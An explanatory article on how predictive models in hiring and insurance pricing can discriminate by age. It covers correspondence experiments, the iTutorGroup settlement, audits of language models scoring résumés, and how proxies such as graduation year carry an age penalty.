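# Age discrimination by predictive models in hiring and insurance pricing

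## What is age discrimination by a predictive model?

Age discrimination is unfair treatment of people because of their age. A predictive model is a computer program that learns from past records how people's characteristics relate to an outcome, such as success in a job or the cost of an insurance claim, and then estimates that outcome for someone new. Employers use such models to rank applicants, and insurers use them to set premiums. Age can affect the result directly, as an input to the model, or indirectly, through other facts that indicate age, such as the year an applicant finished school. Older people are often disadvantaged, though young drivers usually pay more for motor insurance.

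### One job applicant and one insurance customer

Suppose a 58-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job online. Software turns the application into a list of features, such as job titles, years of experience, gaps between jobs, qualifications and their dates, and perhaps test results. A model then converts the features into a score that the employer uses to rank, accept or reject applicants. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes this step in a general form. A person with features x has a true probability r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x) of the outcome Y, which the score s(x) approximates, sometimes only loosely. A threshold t turns the score into an action. For example, an employer might advance every applicant with s(x) ≥ t and reject the rest.

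The model only scores applicants. People decide what Y stands for (such as a manager's rating or staying two years), where to set the threshold, and whom to interview among those who clear it. The recruiter reviews only the applicants who clear the threshold, so if it is 0.50 and the bookkeeper scores 0.48, even a careful recruiter will never see the bookkeeper's application.

Applicants seldom learn which step stopped them. In *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, Manasturean recounts that Derek Mobley, who is suing the hiring-software company Workday, had sent more than 150 applications when he received an email about one of them at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend. He concluded that no human had sent it. One vendor's software may also serve many employers, so a person who scores low for one job may score low for others. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined screening data from pymetrics,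 a seller of hiring assessments. Among people who made between 2 and 13 applications, getting the same outcome every time was considerably more common than the study's statistical baseline predicted.

Suppose a 72-year-old driver asks for a quote. The insurer has to set a price before anyone knows what the driver's claims will cost, which is why *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) describes the industry's production cycle as inverted. From the customer's rating factors x (age, car, address, past claims), a model estimates μ(x) = E[Y | X = x], where Y is now the total loss on the policy over a year. This is the actuarially fair premium, the expected claims of people with the same rating factors, before expenses and profit. In the paper's motor data, the average policyholder had an 8.67% chance of making a claim in a year. If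 every claim cost €3,000, the fair premium for that average customer would be about €260. The insurer then adds expenses and a margin, and may adjust the price again for commercial reasons, sometimes with a further model.

Insurance pricing has a constraint that hiring lacks. An insurer wants its predictions to match actual losses on average, E[m(X)] = E[Y] for a model m, which Charpentier and colleagues call the balance property. To keep this balance, an insurer that lowers premiums for one age group must raise them for another. The typical harm also differs. The bookkeeper is rejected, while the driver usually gets a policy but pays more for it, although insurers can also refuse cover.

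### The basic terms

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of age, as when a program rejects every applicant over 55. Disparate impact arises when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages an age group without sufficient justification, as when an employer considers only people who graduated in the past five years for a job that does not require recent study. The concept of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 U.S. Supreme Court case about race. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. The company's motive did not matter, but Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the same disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the work. In the Workday litigation, according to Manasturean, the judge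 dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claim go forward.

A proxy is a feature that carries information about age and so can stand in for it, like the graduation year on a CV. New proxies keep appearing. Daily Journal's *The new frontier of age discrimination* (2026) warns that employers may use a lack of "AI fluency" as a pretext for excluding older workers. An age-blind model is one whose developer has removed age from its inputs, but those inputs may still include proxies. Proxies are harder to deal with in insurance, because one feature can both reveal a protected trait and raise the risk. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) illustrates this with the EU's ban on pricing by gender. The ban requires π(x, man) = π(x, woman) for every risk profile x, where π is the premium, but an insurer can comply while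 using a rating factor that correlates strongly with gender and is also a true risk factor. Similarly, high blood pressure is more common among older people and raises expected medical claims at any age.

Statistical discrimination is judging an individual by the average of their group. An insurer does this when it charges a careful 19-year-old the price of an average 19-year-old. It requires no hostility towards the group. Economists contrast it with taste-based discrimination, in which a decision maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group, for instance by rejecting a strong applicant who belongs to it. Insurers are in the business of sorting customers by risk, so a group average's ability to predict claims cannot by itself show whether using it is fair.

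A model's scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the applicants it scores as 20% likely to quit within a year do quit. Calibration is desirable, but Corbett-Davies and Goel show that it guarantees little. A bank that scored borrowers by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, could have calibrated scores and still deny loans to creditworthy people in poorer districts. Age can be used the same way. If 30% of applicants over 55 would leave within a year, a model that gives all of them a score of 30% is calibrated for that group, even though it scores someone about to retire the same as someone who means to work until 70.

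### How age differs from race and sex

People tolerate rules based on age that they would not tolerate if they were based on race or sex. The philosopher Axel Gosseries notes that at the start of the COVID pandemic, giving the elderly lower priority in intensive care caused far less outcry than a rule based on skin colour probably would have. The usual explanation is that everyone who lives long enough passes through every age group. American constitutional law relies partly on this reasoning. Massachusetts made Robert Murgia, a state police officer, retire at 50, four months after he passed a demanding medical examination. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the retirement law, reasoning in part that old age marks "a stage that each of us will reach" given a normal lifespan.

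The argument rests on what philosophers call the complete-life view. Its core claim, as Gosseries (2023) puts it in *Complete Life Equality, Sufficiency And Efficiency*, is that fairness should compare people's whole lives rather than how they are doing at one moment. A voting age of 18 excludes every generation in turn, so it need not leave anyone worse off over a lifetime, whereas a rule that excluded women would leave them worse off. Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination*, calls this the comes-to-us-all argument and thinks it has some force, but less than people suppose.

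But for someone like the bookkeeper, whom employers reject at 58, the fact that they were once 30 does not make up for the lost salary. Gosseries (2014), in *What Makes Age Discrimination Special?*, doubts that being shut out of some opportunities from age 60 until death is significantly less serious than being shut out for life as a woman or as a member of an ethnic group. Bidadanure (2023), in *Justice Across Ages*, a reply to critics, holds that an unfair loss at one time will typically justify compensation later. Someone rejected at 58 has little working life left in which to receive that compensation.

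The argument is even weaker when rules change over time. Lifetime losses and gains cancel out only if the same rule applies to each generation at every stage of life, and Gosseries observes that introducing, moving or abolishing an age limit affects successive generations differently. Screening models are a recent change of this kind. Someone who is 58 in 2026 was 30 in 1998, when few employers had predictive models that could favour the young. A model that favours younger applicants now puts that person at a disadvantage without their having benefited from one when they were young.

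Not everyone takes a turn at being disadvantaged by age discrimination. Sá Valente (2023), in *Longevity and Age-Group Justice*, argues that a theory of justice between young and old must also address unequal lifespans. Growing older also tends to disadvantage women more than men, and people of the same chronological age can differ widely in biological age, which depends on health and fitness. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that some forms of age discrimination affect only some people. For example, a model that uses health data may penalise an unhealthy 45-year-old and spare a fit 65-year-old.

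Even a rule that treats everyone equally over a lifetime needs a reason. Gosseries imagines a society in which men and women swap roles every year, with one sex holding political power and the other having exclusive access to paid work. Nobody need be worse off over a complete life, but the scheme restricts everyone's freedom, and dividing the roles by sex serves no useful purpose. Similarly, an employer who rejects an applicant because of age may argue that old age comes to everyone. That may weaken the applicant's complaint, but it doesn't justify the rejection.

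If there is a ground, it has to come from what age predicts. Age has no natural cut-off. In an opinion that Gosseries discusses, an Advocate General of the EU's Court of Justice called sex an essentially binary criterion and age "a point on a scale", so distinctions by age can be finer. An insurer can, for example, set a separate price for each year of age. The lack of a natural cut-off also makes unfairness harder to measure, because anyone who tests a model for age bias must first decide where "older" begins. A gap that appears with a cut-off of 55 may not appear with a cut-off of 40.

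How well age predicts other traits depends on the stage of life. Gosseries argues that age is a fairly reliable sign of driving ability below 25 or of health above 85, but that many other factors often matter more when comparing a 35-year-old with a 45-year-old. If that is right, age is least informative to an employer about the people who make up most of the applicant pool. It is highly informative to insurers of old-age risks, and research on fair pricing uses it as a predictor. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) describes a network trained to remove information about a sensitive attribute from a customer's other data, after which age is entered directly into each prediction.

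The reliability of age as a proxy does not settle whether using it is justified, because social practices can help make it reliable. Where schools exclude girls, sex predicts schooling very well, but hardly anyone thinks this excuses an employer who selects by sex. Similarly, if firms stop training their staff at 50, age will come to predict outdated skills, and a model fitted to those firms' records will pick up the pattern. Gosseries adds that age loses its justification as a proxy wherever the law already requires an individual assessment of the same ability. Murgia made a similar complaint, since the state already examined its officers every year. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the examinations made the scheme more rational, because they removed officers under 50 who were less healthy than the best 50-year-olds. That reasoning was enough to meet the lenient constitutional test for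 age limits, but it does not explain why an officer who had passed the examination should have to retire at 50.

Young people can also be the disadvantaged group. The standard example is a 20-year-old with a clean record who pays a high motor premium. *Are early-age limits morally worse than late-age ones?*, a note Gosseries wrote for a 2022 workshop, finds that the two main justifications for age rules support different conclusions about rules that disadvantage the young. One justification is that age indicates ability, and a low age may be a slightly more reliable indicator than a high one because people's lives are more alike at the start than at the end. The other is that age indicates how many opportunities a person has already had. Young people have had fewer, so denying them something is harder to defend.

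### The law in outline, and three safeguards

US federal law on age discrimination in employment protects only workers aged 40 and over, which Gosseries calls puzzling. EU employment law, under Directive 2000/78, covers all ages but allows more exceptions for age than for other traits. For example, employers may set maximum recruitment ages if these are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, according to a presentation from ERA, the Academy of European Law. Outside employment, the EU has directives on access to goods and services for sex and race but not for age. Insurers may therefore often set premiums by age where they may not set them by sex, and a model that uses age in a way that would expose an employer to a lawsuit can be ordinary in insurance pricing.

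Developers can also restrict a model before any employer or insurer receives it. In *Completion vs Optimality*, Maass and Janzen (2026) simulate how physical damage accumulates over a bricklayer's 49-year career, and they acknowledge a risk of discriminatory reuse. An employer or a disability insurer would be interested in a forecast of when a worker's knees will fail. The study illustrates three safeguards. Aggregate-only calibration sets a model's parameters to match population statistics, without using individual records (this is different from having calibrated scores). Population-level simulation runs the model on invented people and reports results for the group. Withholding an individual-prediction interface means not releasing any function or service that uses one person's data to make a prediction for that person.

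## Do automated hiring tools treat older applicants worse?

Some automated hiring tools treat older applicants worse. In the clearest case, one employer's software rejected everyone above a fixed age, and the employer paid to settle the lawsuit that followed. The evidence on tools that score applicants with a predictive model is mixed. Researchers have mostly tested general-purpose language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which favoured older workers in some tasks and younger ones in others. Little information is public about the products employers buy. The evidence about human recruiters is much stronger, and it provides a baseline for judging software that does part of their work and may learn from their past decisions.

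### How employers respond to older applicants

Economists measure hiring discrimination with correspondence experiments. They send fictitious applications to real job openings and count the callbacks (interview invitations or other positive replies). They choose at random which applicants appear older, so if those applicants get fewer callbacks, age is the likely reason.

*Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (2019), by David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button, reports one of the largest of these experiments. The researchers sent more than 40,000 applications to about 13,000 openings in 12 US cities. The invented applicants were around 30, 50 or 65 years old, and employers could work out their ages from the year they finished high school. Among women applying for administrative jobs, employers called back 14.4% of the youngest group, 10.3% of the middle group and 7.6% of the oldest.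 In retail sales, the oldest women received 36% fewer callbacks than the youngest, and the oldest men 30% fewer. Employers hiring security guards preferred the youngest men to both older groups, while for janitors only the oldest group did clearly worse.

The experiment also dealt with a problem in earlier ones, which usually gave old and young applicants the same few years of experience to make them comparable. An employer may reject a 65-year-old with the work history of a 30-year-old because of the missing decades. Neumark and colleagues therefore gave some older applicants careers as long as their age would suggest. They also corrected for a possible bias that could hide discrimination. If older people vary more in skills that a résumé doesn't show, an employer looking for an exceptional candidate has a reason to call more of them. After these corrections, the evidence of discrimination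 remained strong for older women but became considerably weaker for older men.

Four low-wage occupations in one country can't represent all hiring. *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) combined 306 correspondence experiments from around the world on age and nine other grounds of discrimination. For each experiment, it divided the disadvantaged group's callback rate by the comparison group's. The pooled ratio for older applicants was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.67), or about 42% fewer positive replies. By 2023 the team reported a lower worldwide figure of 34%. The 2021 analysis found a larger shortfall in Europe (49%) than in the United States (31%), even though the "older" applicants were only 37 to 56 in the European experiments and 50 to 66 in the American ones. It found no sign that the penalty had changed over time. IZA World of Labor's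 *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* ranks the penalty for older age above the average penalty for race and ethnicity.

The pooled figure combines age experiments whose results vary a lot. Lippens and colleagues estimate that about 82% of that variation reflects real differences, not chance, and the experiments define "older" differently. The analysis leaves out unpublished work and anything not in English. Only two experiments tested for a penalty against younger applicants, too few to say much about it.

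Callbacks also don't show an employer's motive. An employer who ignores a 60-year-old may dislike older workers or may be using statistical discrimination, such as assuming that 60-year-olds will soon retire. The researchers see only the reply, so they can't tell whether a person or a program rejected the applicant, and some of the rejections in this "human" baseline may have come from software.

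### The age limit in iTutorGroup's software

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, and its application form asked for a date of birth. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The agency counted more than 200 qualified applicants whom the software rejected because of their age in 2020. It sued in 2022. The following year iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants, less than $1,900 each on average, while denying that it had done anything wrong.

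One rejected applicant exposed the rule by applying again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details. The company then offered the applicant an interview.

The software in the complaint compared applicants' dates of birth with a cut-off, which is a plain case of disparate treatment. It made no predictions, although commentators often call this the EEOC's first settlement over artificial intelligence. The case shows that an employer can automate an age limit and apply it to hundreds of people before anyone notices, but it is not evidence of whether a model that learns from data would penalise age without such an instruction.

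A learned penalty would also be harder to catch. One repeated application was enough to expose iTutorGroup's rule because the rule always produced the same result for a given age and sex. A predictive model might take two points off an older applicant's score, and the deduction might depend on the rest of the résumé. Detecting that would require many pairs of applications and preferably the scores, which applicants almost never see.

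### Résumés that ChatGPT wrote and rated

In June 2024, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT, running OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations (*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, 2025). Most of the prompts included one of 32 names, 16 female and 16 male, chosen so that the two sets were similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to score each résumé from 1 to 100.

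When given a female name rather than a male one, ChatGPT invented an applicant who was on average 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. US census data show no clear difference between the ages of working women and men. The researchers found the same distortion in the material such models learn from, including images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites. Women appeared younger than men in this material, especially in high-status occupations.

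Older applicants tended to get higher scores. The correlation between age and score was 0.27, so age accounted for about 7% of the variation. With occupation and name held constant, the estimated effect of age was 0.04. If that figure is in points per year, an applicant 30 years older would score a little over one point higher out of 100. The effect is small, but one point can matter when many applicants have nearly the same score and the employer interviews only the top few.

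Age helped men more than women. Older men received the highest scores, and older women scored above younger women. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reported that the bot ranked female applicants as less qualified than male ones, but young women scored higher than young men. Guilbeault told the magazine that companies trying to diversify hire young women and then don't promote them. A tool that favours young women and older men would fit that pattern, since it would help women get junior jobs and hold them back from senior ones.

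People showed a similar preference. In an experiment with 459 Americans, Guilbeault and colleagues asked a control group for the ideal hiring age for each occupation. The more strongly participants associated an occupation with men, the older the age they recommended (a correlation of 0.58).

ChatGPT gave older applicants higher scores, whereas the employers in the correspondence experiments preferred younger ones. These scores don't show that ChatGPT prefers older people, because the statistical analysis held occupation and name constant but not experience. ChatGPT had made up each applicant's age and career together, and older people usually have more experience. The extra points may therefore have rewarded experience, which an employer may lawfully value. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to change an applicant's age without changing their experience.

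The invented résumés also described tidy careers, written to suit the job. The 58-year-old bookkeeper from the earlier example may have a gap after a redundancy, a qualification from the 1990s and a last job less senior than the one before. A test on the invented résumés can miss any penalty a model attaches to such features.

### Stated opinions, forced choices and refusals

Another way to test a model is to ask for its opinion. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, gave ten language models two mirrored statements. One was that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers, and the other swapped the two groups. Each model responded to each statement 30 times in each of 12 languages, which makes 720 responses per model. The researchers converted these to a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). If A(older) is a model's average agreement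 with the statement favouring older workers and A(younger) its average agreement with the other, then

lean towards older workers = (A(older) − A(younger)) / 2.

A model scores zero if it agrees, or disagrees, with every statement to the same degree. The original paper uses the opposite sign, so its negative scores indicate a lean towards older workers. The table gives results for five of the ten models.

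| Model | Agreement that younger workers are the better hires | Agreement that older workers are the better hires | Lean towards older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.94 | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.12 | −0.03 | +0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.92 | −0.43 | +0.25 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | −0.07 |

Nine of the ten models leaned towards older workers. The paper's abstract says all ten did, but its results show that Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Flash leaned the other way, though by too little to distinguish from zero. Of the six workplace topics in the study, age produced the weakest leanings overall.

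Of the ten models, only Llama 4 Maverick agreed on average that older workers are better hires. Guey and colleagues describe the models as weakly endorsing that claim, but their averages are consistent only if most of the models rejected it, as the table shows. GPT-5.2 disagreed with that claim and, more firmly, with the claim that younger workers are better hires. For the nine models that didn't agree, a "lean towards older workers" mainly means a stronger objection to the claim favouring the young than to the one favouring the old.

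Employers use models to choose between applicants, and those choices can differ from the models' responses to general statements about older workers. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) applied ten bias tests, some published and some home-made, to ten models. Eight of the tests covered age. Responses to the mirrored statements again leaned towards older workers. Another test described two equally good candidates, one younger and one older, and offered no neutral option. The models that chose leaned towards the younger candidate.

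Unlike the choices on age, the models' choices on gender and class went against the usual stereotypes. In the same forced-choice test, they favoured women over men, and they favoured candidates from working-class backgrounds over those from elite ones in 273 of 278 decisions. Their responses to the mirrored statements also went against the stereotypes on both traits. Developers may have trained their models harder against favouring men or the privileged than against favouring the young, but the test did not examine causes.

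Two of the models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave no usable answer to any of the age questions. Claude refused outright in 83% of its responses and was noncommittal in the rest, although it refused only 8% of the time when the candidates differed in social class. Refusing is arguably the right response, but it makes the average harder to interpret, because the lean towards younger candidates reflects only the models that chose. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately. Counting a refusal as unbiased gives a model credit for not answering, and counting it as neutral records a bias of zero when none was measured.

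A refusal in this test also may not carry over to ordinary screening. The question made age the obvious difference between the candidates, whereas an employer asks for a score without mentioning age, and the résumé contains dates that suggest it. A model that declines to pick the younger of two labelled candidates could still give a lower score to a résumé with a 1989 graduation date.

The evidence that the models favour younger people is weak. The forced-choice test had only 12 questions about age, each asked three times, and the researchers rebuilt all the tests instead of running the original code. Another test, which uses ambiguous questions to check whether a model relies on stereotypes, averaged close to zero on age because models leaned in opposite directions, so the average can hide clear biases in individual models.

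An employer that switches models because of a single age-bias score has little reason to expect less bias, because such tests have not been shown to agree reliably on which models are less biased. For gender and social class, the tests agreed on how to rank the models no better than chance. For age, there seemed to be some agreement. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.32, and a value that high would arise by chance 1.2% of the time. But this result rested on the seven models that gave usable answers to every test. When Guey and colleagues dropped two tests on which the models had barely differed, the probability of a chance result rose to 14%, and they decline to rely on the finding.

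### Matched résumés

The most direct test would copy the correspondence experiments, giving a model two résumés that differ only in the applicant's age. This is harder for age than for race or sex. An auditor can suggest a different race by changing only the name, but making an applicant 30 years older means either adding 30 years of work, which also adds experience, or leaving those years empty, which creates a gap. Neumark and colleagues addressed this by sending employers more than one kind of older applicant. An audit of software could likewise compare a younger applicant with two older ones, one with a full career and one with the same recent experience as the younger applicant.

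Several large audits from 2026 use matched candidates, but they don't isolate age. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya et al., 2026) comes closest. It tested six models on pairs of candidates with identical qualifications, including 150 pairs competing for a job. In 30 of those pairs, one candidate was over 60. That candidate also differed from the other in race, and often in gender, so any effect of age can't be separated from the effects of race and gender.

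In the audit by Bhargava and colleagues, all six models favoured whichever candidate came first when forced to choose between identical ones. This is a problem for any test that makes a model choose. The main tests always listed the candidate from the more privileged group first, which could make a model that favoured disadvantaged candidates look as if it did the opposite. After the researchers reversed the order and averaged the results, the models' choices leaned towards the disadvantaged candidate. An age audit that always listed the younger applicant first could mislead in the same way. Order could also affect real hiring decisions if an employer's software sorted applicants by graduation year before passing them to a model, because either older or younger applicants would then have the advantage of coming first.

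Language models also often pick one of two equally qualified applicants, even when they can decline to choose. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, using pairs of résumés built from 186 real job advertisements. When one applicant was clearly better qualified, Claude Sonnet 4 picked that applicant 96% of the time, and many other models did less well. The study looked at race and gender, and in some occupations certain models favoured Black and female applicants. Because qualifications can't explain a choice between equal applicants, age could also influence it, but the results don't show which age group would benefit.

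An audit's result can also depend on what the auditor asks the model to produce. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying the signs of gender and race but keeping the work history the same. Five models then estimated a salary for each applicant, suggested suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Every model estimated higher average salaries for men, by between 1% and 2.8%, but the lists of suggested jobs differed only slightly between men and women. An auditor who looked only at the job lists would have missed the salary gap. Similarly, a model might shortlist older applicants at the same rate as younger ones and still suggest lower pay for them.

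### What is known about the products employers use

All of these audits tested general-purpose models under laboratory conditions. Their results are relevant to employers who use such models without modification. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies do this, and they mention anecdotal evidence of recruiters using the models without their employer's permission. They also note that business secrecy makes reliable statistics on automated screening hard to get, and they use the word "allegedly" when reporting the widely repeated figure that about 90% of employers use some form of it.

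Specialised hiring products may behave differently from ChatGPT. A vendor may train a model on one employer's past hires, add the results of tests or games, and let the employer set the cutoff score. If the recruiters who made those hires called back far fewer older applicants, the model can learn to score older applicants lower, and ChatGPT's scores for invented résumés would not reveal this. The vendor may also have removed dates or tested for age gaps before selling the product. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened, because they see neither the scores nor the applicants' ages. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday concerns a commercial product of this kind.

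How much recruiters rely on the software also matters. Guey and colleagues cite research by Wilson and Caliskan in which people working with biased AI recommendations followed the bias up to 90% of the time. A recruiter who has the final say may therefore do little to correct a ranking that puts older applicants near the bottom.

Researchers would need callback rates by age, from similar jobs filled with and without a hiring tool, to tell whether the tool treats older applicants worse than recruiters do. A biased tool could still treat them better than employers who give older applicants 31% to 49% fewer positive replies. It could also do more harm than a single prejudiced recruiter if many employers used it.

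## How does a model use age when it is never given it?

A model can use age without receiving it, because other facts about a person carry much of the same information. Suppose a vendor deletes the date of birth from an employer's records and trains a hiring model on what remains. If the employer's recruiters marked older applicants down, features common among those applicants will appear alongside low ratings, and the model will learn to score people with those features lower. Almost every career history or insurance record contains features that vary with age, so a model can use age in this way without estimating it.

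### Where age shows in a record

The graduation year is the strongest sign of age on a résumé. Assuming they graduated at 22, an applicant who finished a degree in 1990 is about 58 in 2026, and the assumption is wrong only for people who studied unusually early or late. Years of experience set a minimum age. Old software is a weaker sign, but a bookkeeper who lists Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet program from the 1980s, probably learned it decades ago. Employment gaps are weaker still, because people of every age have them, though a longer working life allows for more of them. Retirement Living, a consumer website for older Americans, reports that Heather Tinsley-Fix of AARP, the US organisation for older people, warned the EEOC about algorithms picking up on graduation dates and years of experience.

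Names and hobbies also indicate age. In *Implicit Age Cues in Resumes*, Derous and Decoster (2017) asked 610 recruiters how old certain first names seemed, from 1 (very young) to 5 (very old). Fons and Frans averaged 4.0, and Jens and Niels averaged 2.1. Bridge clubs and pigeon keeping scored 4.1, while activities such as snowboarding scored 2.0.

Insurance records also contain proxies for age. A customer with a 35-year credit history must be at least 35, a retired customer is probably over 60, and someone who bought a policy as an adult and has stayed with the insurer for 40 years is at least in their late fifties. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found in a 2007 report that some of the credit-record features used in American credit scores partly acted as proxies for age, which slightly lowered older people's scores. The features did not act as proxies for race, ethnicity or sex.

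It is less clear how accurately software can recover age from a résumé. The usual test is to remove the trait from the text and train a second model to predict it from what remains. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) sets up this test for anonymised German résumés, but only for gender and ethnicity, not age. The recruiters' ratings show that people can tell old-sounding names from young-sounding ones, but not how many years off their guesses would be. Still, a rough signal that separates most 35-year-olds from most 60-year-olds is enough for a hiring model to penalise applicants for their age.

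### How a penalty moves from age to experience

A short calculation shows what happens to the other features when a developer removes age. Let x be an applicant's experience and a their age, both measured from the average. Suppose past recruiters rated applicants by the rule

y = bx + ga,

where b is the value they placed on experience and g is what they added or subtracted for age. Experience and age rise together, so write a = dx + u. Here d is how much age changes with each unit of experience, and u is the part of a person's age that experience doesn't explain. Substituting gives

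y = bx + g(dx + u) = (b + gd)x + gu.

A model given only x can't use u, so it learns a weight of b + gd for experience. Statisticians call the extra term, gd, omitted-variable bias.

If b = 1, g = −0.8 and d = 0.9, the weight on experience becomes 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. It falls by almost three quarters because past recruiters penalised age. The finished model has no visible age penalty, because it still rewards experience, but it does so much less than the recruiters did when they compared people of the same age.

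The table compares three applicants who all have one unit more experience than average.

| Applicant | Age (a) | Past recruiters' rating | Age-blind model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical age for that experience | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Younger than usual | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Older than usual | 1.3 | −0.04 | 0.28 |

Removing age from the model makes no difference to the typical experienced applicant. Applicants who are old for their experience, perhaps because they changed careers late, do better than before. Those who are young for their experience do worse, because they are in effect penalized for an age they haven't reached.

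If the model also has the graduation year, it can recover the recruiters' rule completely. Let k be the graduation year, scaled so that k = −a. The rule y = x − 0.8a becomes y = x + 0.8k, and a model trained on x and k will give experience its full weight and add 0.8 for each unit of later graduation. Deleting the age column therefore doesn't change the model's predictions. If the graduation year is deleted too, the model gives experience less weight instead.

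The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If claims fall as young drivers get older, a motor insurer's model without age will overstate how much staying with the insurer reduces claims, because long-standing customers are older. Real models have hundreds of features and fit curves as well as straight lines, so the effect of the missing age variable spreads over many weights and is hard to find by inspecting any one of them. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a way to remove such proxy effects while predicting more accurately than a model without the contested features.

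### Three causes that look alike

In the example, g was negative because recruiters disliked older applicants. But the algebra is the same whatever the cause, and a low score for older people can have at least three causes.

One way a model can pick up age bias is from its labels, the outcomes that a developer trains it to predict, such as a manager's rating or whether the employer hired someone. If a label records a past decision, a model that predicts it perfectly also reproduces any prejudice in that decision. In *Prime Years, Hidden Bias*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 million applications on a large Chinese job platform and compared applicants with others one year older. The chance of being hired fell after 30, most sharply between 35 and 50, and the decline began earlier for women. A model trained on this platform's hires would learn to rate a 40-year-old as a worse applicant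 than a 30-year-old.

Another possibility is that age does predict the outcome. This depends heavily on what the employer asks the model to predict. Derous and Decoster cite earlier research finding that age doesn't predict job performance, but age obviously helps predict who will retire within five years. In insurance the link is often strong, and the label is usually the cost of claims, which doesn't depend on a recruiter's opinion.

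The training data may also contain too few older people. If 9,500 of 10,000 records belong to people under 50, a model can fit the data well overall while making large errors about everyone else. If younger employees with a gap on their résumé tended to quit soon after they were hired, the model will apply that pattern to the 58-year-old bookkeeper, whose gap followed a redundancy and may not predict quitting. Such errors can raise older people's scores as well as lower them.

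An auditor who sees only the scores can't tell these causes apart. Two experiments would help.

| Cause of the lower scores | Retrain on an outcome that past recruiters didn't judge | Add many more records of older people |
|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Gap shrinks | Gap stays |
| True link between age and the outcome | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Too few older people | Gap may stay | Gap shrinks, if the errors had lowered scores |

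When a model is trained on recruiters' biased ratings, more data doesn't remove the bias and only makes the model's estimate of it more precise. Checking whether scores are calibrated separately for older people helps detect sparse data, but it can miss this bias because the model can be perfectly calibrated to the biased ratings.

Hiring models are hard to audit because employers learn how people perform only if they hire them. If an employer turned away most applicants over 55, the few it accepted were probably exceptional, so their records are a poor guide to how the rest would have performed. The clearest evidence would come from an employer that interviewed or hired some applicants at random, regardless of their scores. An auditor can also accidentally hide age discrimination. For example, comparing only applicants who graduated in the same year removes nearly all the age differences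 the audit was meant to examine.

### Which features count as proxies?

In the best-known legal account, *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) treat proxy discrimination as a special kind of disparate impact. A neutral-looking practice qualifies only if it is useful to the firm at least partly because it disadvantages the protected group.

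In their example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which are linked to certain cancers. To find out what membership stands in for, an analyst can add the suspected trait to the model. If the analyst added each customer's genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, which would show that it was a proxy for genetic risk. Adding race would probably leave membership as predictive as before, so the insurer would not be discriminating by proxy on race, even if most of the people paying more were Black.

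This can happen without the insurer in this example intending it or knowing about it. Prince and Schwarcz argue that unintentional proxy discrimination by AI is "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids the use of a trait that helps predict the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. If the obvious proxies are banned, the model relies on less obvious ones, as when the penalty moved from graduation year to experience in the calculation above.

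The test works well for graduation year, which adds no information once a model has age. It works badly for experience. Adding age to the model in the calculation raises the weight on experience from 0.28 to 1, so experience becomes more useful. By this test experience isn't a proxy for age, although it is the feature that causes the age penalty.

*Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) raises a different problem, using the example of a bank whose model predicts loan repayment from postcodes, to the disadvantage of Black and Latino borrowers. Postcodes would still predict repayment after the bank controlled for race, because they also reflect income and wealth. Hellman reads Prince and Schwarcz as saying that a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its link with the protected trait, so the postcode would not count. Their own phrase, "at least in part",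 is looser, and under it the postcode might count.

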